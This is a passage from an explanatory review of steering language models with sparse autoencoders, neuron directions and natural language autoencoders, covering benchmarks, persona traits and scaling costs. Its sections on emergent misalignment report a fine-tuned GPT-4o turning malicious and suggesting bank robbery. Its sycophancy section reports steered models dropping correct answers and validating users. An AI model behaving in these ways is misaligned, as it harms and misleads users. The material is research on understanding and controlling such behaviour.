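The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds. Wu and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found the best latents. The tags are also simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but the comparison uses its old score. The procedure also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different collection of SAEs.

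When Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering latents by output score, steering got only modestly worse, which seems to conflict with the work on output scores. Latents chosen only for what they detect could still steer, perhaps because each had to be active across much of a post. A latent that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball probably represents the subject, while one that peaks on a single word may represent only that word. AxBench selected latents by peak activation, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

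The judge also made mistakes. A latent for Spain led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, and a latent for cavalry brought a horse into an answer about a chicken, but the judge gave both replies zero for the concept. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, students tended to give somewhat higher grades than the judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

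### Steering that beat prompting

In Morise's question-asking task, steering often did better than prompting. On Gemma 2 9B, steering produced the intended kind of question more reliably than an instruction for five of the seven kinds. On Llama 3.1 8B, instructions worked fairly well for questions about criteria and causes, but less well than steering for the other kinds.

The test favored steering in some ways. The method had 10,000 to 16,000 examples of each kind of question to learn from. Morise also tried 17 steering strengths and two limits on how far the model could move from ordinary text, then reported Gemma's best score among the settings that kept the output fluent. A single instruction has no such settings to tune, so a fairer test would have tried several instructions and reported the best.

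### Can AI agents choose the latents?

Choosing latents by hand is slow when a dictionary has more than 100,000 of them. *SAEScientist-Bench* measured how well AI agents can choose them instead. Ten agents each searched SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, for the best match to each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. The agents wrote their own test texts, checked which latents were active on them and submitted one latent per concept.

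*SAEScientist-Bench* compares the submissions with latents chosen by experts. Its steering score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_{\text{steered}} - \max(T_{\text{normal}},\, T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

where each $T$ is the average relevance of the replies to the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. $T_{\text{random}}$ comes from steering with a random direction of the same length. If steering raises relevance from 0.5 to 2.5 and the random direction has no effect, the score is 50.

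The best agent at telling the concept apart from similar ones scored 92.9 out of 100, close to the experts' 98.9. The best agent at steering scored 31.5, compared with the experts' 57.8. The agents could look up activations but couldn't try steering before they submitted a latent, whereas some of the expert latents came from Neuronpedia's ready-made steering examples. The shortfall may therefore be due less to the agents' ability than to how little activations reveal about steering. Agents that could test their candidates, or at least see output scores, might close much of the gap.

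### Steering with neurons

A language model already contains a large set of directions that need no SAE. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a fixed output vector $w_i$, and it adds this vector to the residual stream in proportion to its own activation $a_i$. Leaving aside any constant offset, the layer's output is exactly

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

To steer with a neuron, a researcher adds $\alpha\, w_i$ to the activation instead of $\alpha\, d_j$. This method has no reconstruction error because it doesn't approximate the activation.

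In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neuron output vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do. They chose neurons using the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions, and a readout of what each output vector contributes to the model's predictions. The selection was done by either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, without labelled examples or further training. Classifiers trained on examples usually did better than neurons at detecting harmful text.

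Researchers turned to SAEs partly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), points out that such a neuron may still have one consistent effect. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the name "John", which its automatic description doesn't mention. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same distinction between what a unit detects and what it produces matters for SAE latents, and only what it produces matters for steering.

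Cammarata makes a broader case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and attributes the tangled neurons of an early image model to design problems that later models mostly fixed. The essay recommends studying networks directly instead of training a decomposition such as an SAE.

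Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this view on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The Gemma 2 2B SAE on Neuronpedia raises the loss by 3.7% when its reconstructions replace the activations at a single layer. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that keeping a small share of neuron activations can preserve a model's predictions about as well as an SAE does. A language model given short descriptions of neurons could also predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

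*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML) likewise reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. But Goodfire's figure may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and finds that the Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons on each token.

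Sparsity and clear descriptions don't guarantee good steering. Even if neurons steer well, that doesn't prove they are the model's natural units, because Hewitt's artificial vectors also steered a model, although each strength produced a different task. Whether neurons are natural units hardly matters to someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour. If neurons steer as well as trained directions and need no training, an SAE has to offer some other advantage.

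### What an SAE can still add

Examples of a desired behaviour are cheap to obtain when the behaviour is known in advance. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, so a full set of 144 would cost less than a cent. The procedures that made SAEs more competitive often need labelled text too, such as Stack Exchange tags or thousands of sample questions. Anyone with such data could also use it to calculate a mean-difference vector or train an adapter.

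The better argument for SAEs is that they can reveal directions nobody thought to look for. To train a steering vector, researchers must first choose a concept and collect examples of it. An SAE learns its whole dictionary without labels, and researchers can then search it for concepts they didn't expect. One example is the latent for programming errors in Claude 3 Sonnet. A researcher who had collected examples of only one kind of error might have found a narrower direction.

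In this kind of work, steering is a way to test a label. If a latent appears to represent baseball and adding it makes the model produce text about baseball, the label is less likely to be an accident of which texts someone examined. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and doubt that it suits products, but they value it in research.

Neurons weaken this argument because they also exist before anyone labels them. But an SAE trained on the residual stream can learn a direction that comes from attention or from many neurons acting together, which no single neuron's output vector would reveal.

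### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second, shortened copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Unlike an SAE's dictionary, a written description isn't limited to a fixed set of concepts.

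To steer, a researcher edits the description and rebuilds both versions. If $r$ is the activation rebuilt from the original description and $r'$ the one from the edited description, the change to the model is

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{r' - r}{\|r' - r\|}$$

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a hungry rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, cheese and a house, and steered at the end of the first line. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes with strange wording. In another test, the prompt contained a hint that even numbers would be rewarded, although the user had asked for an odd one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

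These autoencoders had an FVU of 20% to 40%. Many SAEs do better, although the figures aren't directly comparable because this method first rescales every activation to the same length. Steering is possible despite the error because it uses only the difference between two reconstructions, so any error they share cancels out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that imperfect reconstruction may be one reason the rhyme changed only half the time. They did not try to outperform other steering methods.

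The descriptions also often contain false details about the text, such as a historical source that it never mentions. General themes are more often right than specific claims, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. A researcher who edits a false detail may therefore be changing something that the activation never represented. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each description requires a language model as large as the one being studied, whereas an SAE needs only its encoder.

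## Can latents change a model's persona?

Steering with a single latent can noticeably change a chat model's persona, though the effect varies widely between traits. Reconstruction error rarely seems to limit the effect. More often, the effect is limited because the latent activates when the trait is present but doesn't cause it, or because the trait has several parts that no single latent covers.

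### Why a persona is harder to steer than a topic

A topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge has its own vocabulary, so its latent is active on recognisable words. A persona shows in how a model handles any subject, and often no particular word reveals it. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, found a latent that tracked conscientiousness, and about 86% of its strongest activations on conscientious sentences fell on full stops, plausibly because the model has processed the whole sentence by then. Someone labelling the latent from those tokens would probably call it a punctuation latent.

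A persona can also involve many latents. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had the chat version of Gemma 3 4B reply to everyday messages, either as the usual assistant or as one of four characters, including an English teacher and a dog. They also had it write stories. At layer 17, halfway through the model, they found 225 latents that distinguished these settings and had a consistent effect when steered. Of these, 44 were prominent in both the assistant's replies and roleplay, but only seven were prominent in both the assistant's replies and stories. The dog and the teacher therefore seem to add to the assistant more than they replace it.

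Different kinds of additions appear at different layers. Five latents at layer 9 changed the tone of the text, compared with 48 at layer 17. The number of latents that introduced a subject linked to a character, such as animals or teaching, rose from two at layer 9 to 42 at layer 22. Four latents at layer 9, and none at the later layers, made the model step out of character and discuss how it would play the part. In longer conversations, the effect appeared only when steering was applied to at least part of a later user message. An edit at one layer, or on the wrong tokens, could therefore miss much of a persona even if the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly. The counts depend on how strictly Danilov and colleagues filtered the latents.

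At layer 22, 90 of the 196 latents that passed came from a single position, the line break just before the model's reply. This is a concern because many SAEs are trained almost entirely on ordinary web text, which has no equivalent position.

### Do SAEs trained on base models fit chat models?

A *base model* only continues text. Developers usually turn it into a chat model by training it on conversations and human preferences. Researchers train many public SAEs on the base model's activations from pretraining text, then apply them to the chat model.

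SAEs trained on a base model work well, on average, on its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 replies with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that base-trained SAEs raised its loss only slightly more than chat-trained ones did. They suggest that chat training mainly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that matter less for predicting the next token. Those new features could still matter a great deal for a persona, and average loss would barely change if an SAE missed them.

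*Llama Scope* (2024) reports that inserting an SAE trained on the Llama 3.1 8B base model raised the loss by 0.162 in that model but only 0.090 in the chat model, at the same L0. The paper attributes the smaller increase to chat tasks being less sensitive to errors, so it isn't evidence that the SAE fits the chat model better.

Base-trained SAEs may fit chat models less well at the deepest layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base-trained and chat-trained SAEs in Dream 7B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens. The two kinds did about equally well at every tested layer except the deepest. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a base-trained SAE explained only about 50% of the variance after the last layer of the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. Even so, its latents captured the directions needed for an intervention that flipped the model's behaviour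 in all 30 test cases.

Fine-tuning an SAE on conversations can improve its reconstruction of a specific direction while barely changing the loss. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with Gemma Scope SAEs at five layers. The loss with reconstructions inserted was similar before and after, but the cosine similarity between the model's refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. At 0.86, the part of the reconstruction perpendicular to the refusal direction is about 51% of the reconstruction's length, and at 0.98 it is about 20%. This error would matter to anyone who steers with a reconstructed direction.

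Another option is to mix conversations into the original training data. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) evaluated Llama 3.1 8B SAEs trained on text that was 35% chat. The SAEs explained 78% of the variance on similar text and 76% on Wikipedia articles, and recovered about 98% of the loss on both. Researchers usually join training documents and cut them into blocks of equal length, which can split a conversation. *Breaking the Block* (2025) reports lower squared error from training on whole conversations.

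Latents from SAEs trained on base models can still steer chat models, though perhaps more weakly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), steering with one latent corrected 4.0% of a base model's faulty programs and 2.9% of the chat model's. The chat model solved more of the problems without steering (38% against 30%), so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to correct.

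### Steering the Big Five personality traits

The Big Five, a standard framework for human personality, consists of agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. Zhang, Wang and Su tried to steer each trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with an SAE made for that model, so a mismatch between base and chat models can't explain their results.

For each trait, they had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences describing opposite reactions to the same situation. At a karaoke night, for example, an extravert energises the room and encourages others to join in, while an introvert watches and sings a few songs. They kept latents that were active in many more of the sentences for one end of the trait than for the other. They then steered the model with these latents and checked whether its answers to open questions showed more or less of the trait.

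Many latents that detected a trait did not steer the model toward it. One latent was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the others, yet steering with it barely changed the model's answers. Of 723 candidates checked, a panel of psychologists judged that only 138 steered as intended. This is a limit of how latents are selected, and it also affects latents for ordinary topics, because a latent that detects something does not always produce it when used for steering.

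Zhang and colleagues then chose a single latent for each trait. They added its direction at plus or minus five times its highest recorded value while the model took a multiple-choice personality test. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that expressed the trait. It also covers a prompting method and contrastive activation addition, listed as "mean difference". In each cell, the first figure is for steering towards the trait and the second for steering away.

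| Trait | Unsteered | One latent | Prompting | Mean difference | Valid answers with mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 / 62.8 | 75.8 / 61.0 | 80.7 / 42.2 | 99.3 / 98.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 / 82.9 | 86.1 / 82.2 | 71.5 / 76.3 | 93.0 / 80.0 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 / 39.7 | 57.2 / 21.5 | 29.5 / 14.3 | 92.4 / 86.2 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 / 10.2 | 22.1 / 12.6 | 92.9 / 12.7 | 14.1 / 28.3 |
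| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 / 51.6 | 61.6 / 40.3 | 61.4 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 97.1 |

Every latent moved its trait in the intended direction at both poles, but by very different amounts. The gap between the poles was 34 percentage points for neuroticism and less than 3 for openness. Conscientiousness had little room to rise because the unsteered model already chose the conscientious answer 87% of the time.

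The mean-difference vector caused the most serious problems with neuroticism. Steering towards the trait left only 14% of answers valid, and the score of 92.9% covers only those answers. In one invalid reply, the model said more than 20 times that it felt stuck in its situation. This does sound neurotic, which suggests that the direction was reasonable but the steering was too strong. Zhang and colleagues used a single strength for this method, taken from earlier work, and a weaker one might have kept more answers valid.

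The chosen latent hardly affected openness. The model can vary on this trait, since prompting and the mean-difference vector both moved it by more than 20 points. Psychologists divide openness into six facets, including fantasy, feelings and an appreciation of art, but the latent was most active on words such as "unconventional", "norms" and "traditional", and seems to cover only attitudes to convention. The effect was probably small because the trait is broad and only one latent was used.

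Steering with the latents left 94% to 99% of answers on the personality test valid. On a test of social skills, gains in one area often came with losses in another. Turning up extraversion raised the score for expressing oneself from 45% to 52% but lowered the score for managing goals from 39% to 29%. Turning up neuroticism lowered the responsibility score from 57% to 43% and raised the creativity score from 63% to 72%. Zhang and colleagues point out that these changes resemble findings about people. Some of the tests are very short, though. The scores for organisational skill are all consistent with a test of 11 questions, where one answer changes the score by about 9 percentage points. The experiments didn't test factual knowledge or mathematics.

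### Combining latents for one trait

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, worked on the same model but used several latents per trait. Their SAE had learned from a million real chatbot conversations. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that encourage a trait and over prompts that discourage it, passed each average through the SAE and compared the latent values. With $\Delta z_i$ as the difference for latent $i$, the steered activation is

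$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha_{+} \sum_{i \in P} |\Delta z_i|\, u_i \;-\; \alpha_{-} \sum_{j \in N} |\Delta z_j|\, u_j$$

Here $P$ contains the latents most linked to the trait, $N$ contains those most linked to its opposite, and each $u$ is a decoder direction scaled to length 1. The second sum supplies the negative coefficients that an SAE can't produce by encoding a steering vector. Courtis and Hu searched for values of $\alpha_{+}$ and $\alpha_{-}$ that made the model express the trait without harming its other performance.

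Averaging activations across prompts before encoding them can hide a relevant latent. Suppose a latent's score before the ReLU is 4 on one prompt in five and −2 on the others. The average score is −0.8, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the latent seems inactive. Encoding each prompt separately and then averaging would give 0.8. Better reconstruction would not fix this problem, because it comes from how latents are selected.

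*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) also builds a persona direction from several latents, but uses it to search for a readable prompt that produces the persona. It sums the latents' encoder vectors instead of their decoder directions. Encoder vectors suit this search because the direction is used to detect whether a prompt has evoked the persona, while the prompt steers the model.

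### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence that latents can control a persona comes from OpenAI. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

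To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. The researchers then applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and compared each latent's average activation on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment.

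The researchers selected the 1,000 latents whose values had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each one, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment and tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. This gave a final set of ten latents.

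The most effective latent, labelled "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model reply like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine latents related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcasm in fiction.

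OpenAI's experiments also suggest why narrow training had broad effects. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original model lowered its loss on every set of incorrect advice, so a model could learn to predict bad advice partly by becoming more like that persona. The persona then also appeared in other conversations.

Here, an SAE trained without any of the chat model's activations still had latents that controlled the model's persona. But villains are common in pretraining text, so the result is weaker evidence that this would work for a trait found mainly in assistants, such as excessive deference to a user.

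The limits that did appear came from how latents were selected and from the misalignment taking several forms. When the researchers ranked latents by their activity on the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, two of the final ten fell outside the top 1,000. Different latents also caused different kinds of harm. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a sarcasm latent caused factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single latent, so fully reproducing or removing such a persona would probably take several.

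Wang and colleagues describe this as a fairly easy case, because they already knew about the bad behaviour and the fine-tuning had been brief. They also found that fine-tuning one misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, which is a simple alternative to steering for anyone who can change the weights.

### Persona vectors that don't start from an SAE

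In Anthropic's *persona vectors* method, published in 2025, researchers first compute a mean-difference vector from examples with and without a trait, and only then use an SAE to help identify what the vector contains. The SAE's dictionary therefore doesn't limit which traits the vector can steer, since the vector can point in a direction that no latent has.

The disadvantage of a mean-difference vector is that it includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples. In the Big Five experiments, steering with the conscientiousness vector made the model less conscientious whether it was steered towards the trait or away from it, which suggests that the vector contained something besides the trait. Single latents had smaller effects on agreeableness and openness but never failed in this way.

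An SAE could help by separating a vector into parts so that researchers can remove the unwanted ones. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained their small SAE on activation differences for this purpose. Mayne and colleagues found that a standard SAE can give a false list of parts, but the error is in the decomposition, and the original vector may still steer well.

### When a label describes only one effect

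A latent that steers a model can still have an effect its label doesn't predict. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. It was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. They added the latent's direction at several strengths while asking the model questions such as whether it was sentient. Activations at the latent's layer had an average length of about 1,600.

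| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At a steering strength of +500, the model began describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". This suggests that the latent doesn't simply cause disclaimers, because a positive strength should then have kept them frequent. Much of the text at +500 was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 replies passed a test for varied wording, compared with 89 without steering.

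The chat version of Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example. Subtracting a similar latent reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of replies and raised the share of replies in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text remained about as varied as normal. The latent's label correctly described when it was active, but not the "we" voice that appeared when its direction was subtracted. This is a failure of labelling, and therefore of latent selection, rather than of reconstruction. The result also suggests that one direction can affect more than one aspect of a persona.

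Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't know how common such cases are. They screened 50 latents in the Qwen model and found no other clear example, but steering strengths high enough to change the model's style usually also made its text repetitive. Standard checks for broken output often missed the repetition because they detect single words repeated many times in a row, not recycled phrases.

Steering several persona latents together can also cause damage that steering each one alone does not. In the Qwen model, suppressing the disclaimer latent and two related ones together replaced the content of some recipes and instructions with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 after adding random directions that distorted the activations about as much. Suppressing any one of the three alone at the same strength left the ordinary tasks intact.

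The SAEs for Qwen and Gemma were trained on base models, so a poor fit to the chat models might have contributed to the damage. But in Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE trained on the chat model, suppressing three latents together still broke 5 of 24 replies to ordinary requests. Pushes of similar size in random directions broke none of 120. Pushing a single latent equally far broke 3 of 24, so much of the damage in this model may have come from the size of the push.

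### Sycophancy and the presence of a user

Earlier attempts to reproduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 with a few latents failed. *No Matter Who You Are* uses an indirect method, steering with latents that track whether the model is addressing someone. It covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers compared texts that differed only in a cue that someone was being addressed. For example, one text might give an instruction to respond to a user while the other gave an instruction to continue a text, or one might state an opinion in the first person and the other in the third. For each cue, they chose the latent most active with an addressee and the latent most active without one. They limited the steering strength so that MMLU accuracy would fall by no more than 5%.

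Adding the latent for a conversational instruction to Gemma's chat model raised the rate at which it abandoned a correct answer under pressure from 75% to 85%. On posts asking for a moral judgement, the model's score for validating the user's view rose from 0.50 to 0.81, while adding the opposing latent lowered it to 0.41. Across all the tests, steering had a statistically significant effect in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma's chat model and 54 of 60 for Llama's, but in none of 32 for Gemma's base model and 4 of 32 for Llama's.

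The base models did represent the addressee. They identified who was being spoken to in a group conversation about as well as the chat models did, and removing the chosen directions generally made them worse at it. The researchers also added the direction of one latent from each base model's SAE to both the base and chat versions of that model. For moral judgements in Gemma, this hardly changed the base model's preference between a sycophantic answer and a critical one, but it raised the chat model's log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 1.74, which multiplies the odds by about 5.7.

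Since the vector was identical in both models, neither reconstruction nor selection can explain the difference. Chat training had changed how the later layers use the information that someone is listening. Sycophancy depends on how those layers use the direction as well as on the direction itself, so even a perfect SAE for the base model could not have shown how strongly the latent would steer the chat model.

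## What changes when the model is larger?

A larger model needs a wider SAE to reach the same reconstruction error, and a wider SAE takes more compute to train. Steering with latents still works on the larger models tested so far, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. However, most of this evidence comes from single tests or demonstrations, few of which include the SAE's reconstruction error.

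### How error falls with width in GPT-4

The main evidence on reconstruction in a large model dates from 2024. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations, five sixths of the way through the model, and fitted a formula to the error they reached once training had converged. For an SAE with $m$ latents, $k$ of them active per token, the error is

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln m - 0.042\ln k \ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

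$L$ is a form of FVU. With 50 active latents, the formula becomes

$$L(m,50) \approx 1.68\, m^{-0.181} + 0.19$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and the second does not depend on width at all.

| Latents | Part that width reduces | Constant part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16 million | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
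| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Halving the first part takes about 46 times as many latents. Allowing more active latents makes extra width more effective, but it barely changes the constant, which falls from 0.20 with 32 active latents to 0.18 with 128. The formula applies only when few latents are active, because reconstruction becomes trivial as their number approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

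Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term, but including one made their curves fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that is much harder for an SAE to model. With 60 active latents, their formula gives a constant of 18.9%, and Engels and colleagues estimated a floor of 18.6% for Gemma 2 9B at about the same L0. So there is no sign that the floor is much higher in GPT-4 than in a far smaller model. The match may be a coincidence, since the SAE designs, layers and texts all differed, and both figures are extrapolations.

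The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the SAE's loss-recovered score was 98.2%.

### Why a larger model needs more latents

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents per token, the larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and widening the SAE reduced the error more slowly. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a larger model represents more features, so a fixed number of active latents covers a smaller share of those present on each token. The Gemma 2 results described earlier also suggest that a larger model needs a wider SAE, but they cover only two model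 sizes.

A formula fitted at one depth may not hold at others. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate formula to each of the 68 layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Five sixths of the way through the models, error fell with width at nearly the same rate as in GPT-4. In the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, it fell more slowly. The GPT-4 formula could therefore overstate how much a wider SAE would reduce error in those layers.

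Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences between layers to the shape of the region the activations occupy. They measured its *intrinsic dimension* (the number of independent ways nearby activations vary) and its curvature (how quickly it bends away from a flat surface). In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone predicted how fast error would fall at layers left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. When whole blocks of layers were left out, dimension and curvature together gave better predictions for them than any formula based only on depth.

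Dimension and curvature tend to rise together in a real model, so Zaher and colleagues separated them by training SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as the SAEs got wider. Curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the error of the widest SAE. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

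These results explain differences between layers better than differences between models, because the main analysis treated the 2B and 9B models separately. The constant term could be estimated at only six layers, and among those, the more curved layers had higher constants. The public SAEs of different widths had received different amounts of training, which could affect the measured rates.

### Extra latents may not find new features

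A wider SAE may spend its new latents on features it already represents. In the earlier hue example, an SAE could keep lowering its error by placing more directions around a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would be worthwhile. They treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. If feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens and contributes a loss of $L_i(m_i)$ when it has $m_i$ latents, training minimises

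$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(m_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i m_i = m$$

Suppose a curved feature occurs on 10% of tokens and already has many latents. If one more latent would lower its loss by 0.001, the average loss over all tokens would fall by 0.0001. For a rare feature that occurs on one token in 100,000, a latent of its own would lower its loss from 1 to nearly 0, but the average loss would fall by only about 0.00001. Giving the latent to the common feature therefore lowers the SAE's average loss about ten times as much.

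The outcome depends on how steeply feature frequencies fall and how slowly the loss on a curved feature falls. Michaud and colleagues assume that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ when features are sorted by frequency, and that the loss on each feature is $m_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to width. If it is smaller, the number of features found is

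$$D(m) \propto m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

It is uncertain whether real SAEs behave like this. The artificial features that absorbed thousands of latents were hollow spheres, on which every point has the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained little from more. They also found few latents in Gemma Scope SAEs whose direction was nearly identical to another's. But Bhalla and colleagues found latents covering overlapping stretches of curves in Llama 3.1 8B. If such overlap is widespread,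 a wider dictionary for a larger model could have a lower error and still lack a latent for a rare behaviour.

### What a large SAE costs

For an activation of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ latents, the encoder and decoder each contain $nm$ weights. There is also one offset for each latent and one for each coordinate of the activation, so the total number of parameters is

$$2nm + m + n$$

Each activation in Gemma 2 2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers. An SAE with 16,384 latents therefore has 2 × 2,304 × 16,384 weights, or about 75.5 million, plus fewer than 19,000 offsets. The table gives the same calculation for wider dictionaries and larger models.

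| Language model | Activation size | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 75 million | 604 million | 4.8 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 117 million | 940 million | 7.5 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 268 million | 2.1 billion | 17 billion |

An SAE with a million latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has more parameters than the language model itself. Training with four-byte numbers and the widely used Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, four times the memory of the weights alone, so the largest SAE in the table would need about 275 gigabytes before storing any activations.

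Activation size grows much more slowly than parameter count. Llama 3.3 70B has almost eight times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, but its activations are only 2.3 times as long. If both SAEs had the same dictionary width, the one for the larger model would need little more than twice as much compute per training token. Most of the extra compute therefore comes from the wider dictionary and longer training that a larger model seems to need.

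For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as $m^{0.65}$. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it grows roughly as $m^{1.65}$. An SAE with 16 times as many latents would need about six times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much compute. By the formula for 50 active latents, training to convergence with 16 million latents instead of 1 million would lower the error only from 0.33 to 0.27. Researchers can stop before convergence, as Gao and colleagues recommend.

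Training an SAE also requires running the language model to produce activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Collecting activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or about 480 GPU-hours. The compressed data filled 33 terabytes, about 11 kilobytes per token, so storage is a serious obstacle to covering every layer of such a model. Even 3 billion tokens is far fewer than the 40 billion used for the GPT-4 SAE.

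### Steering models with 12 and 27 billion parameters

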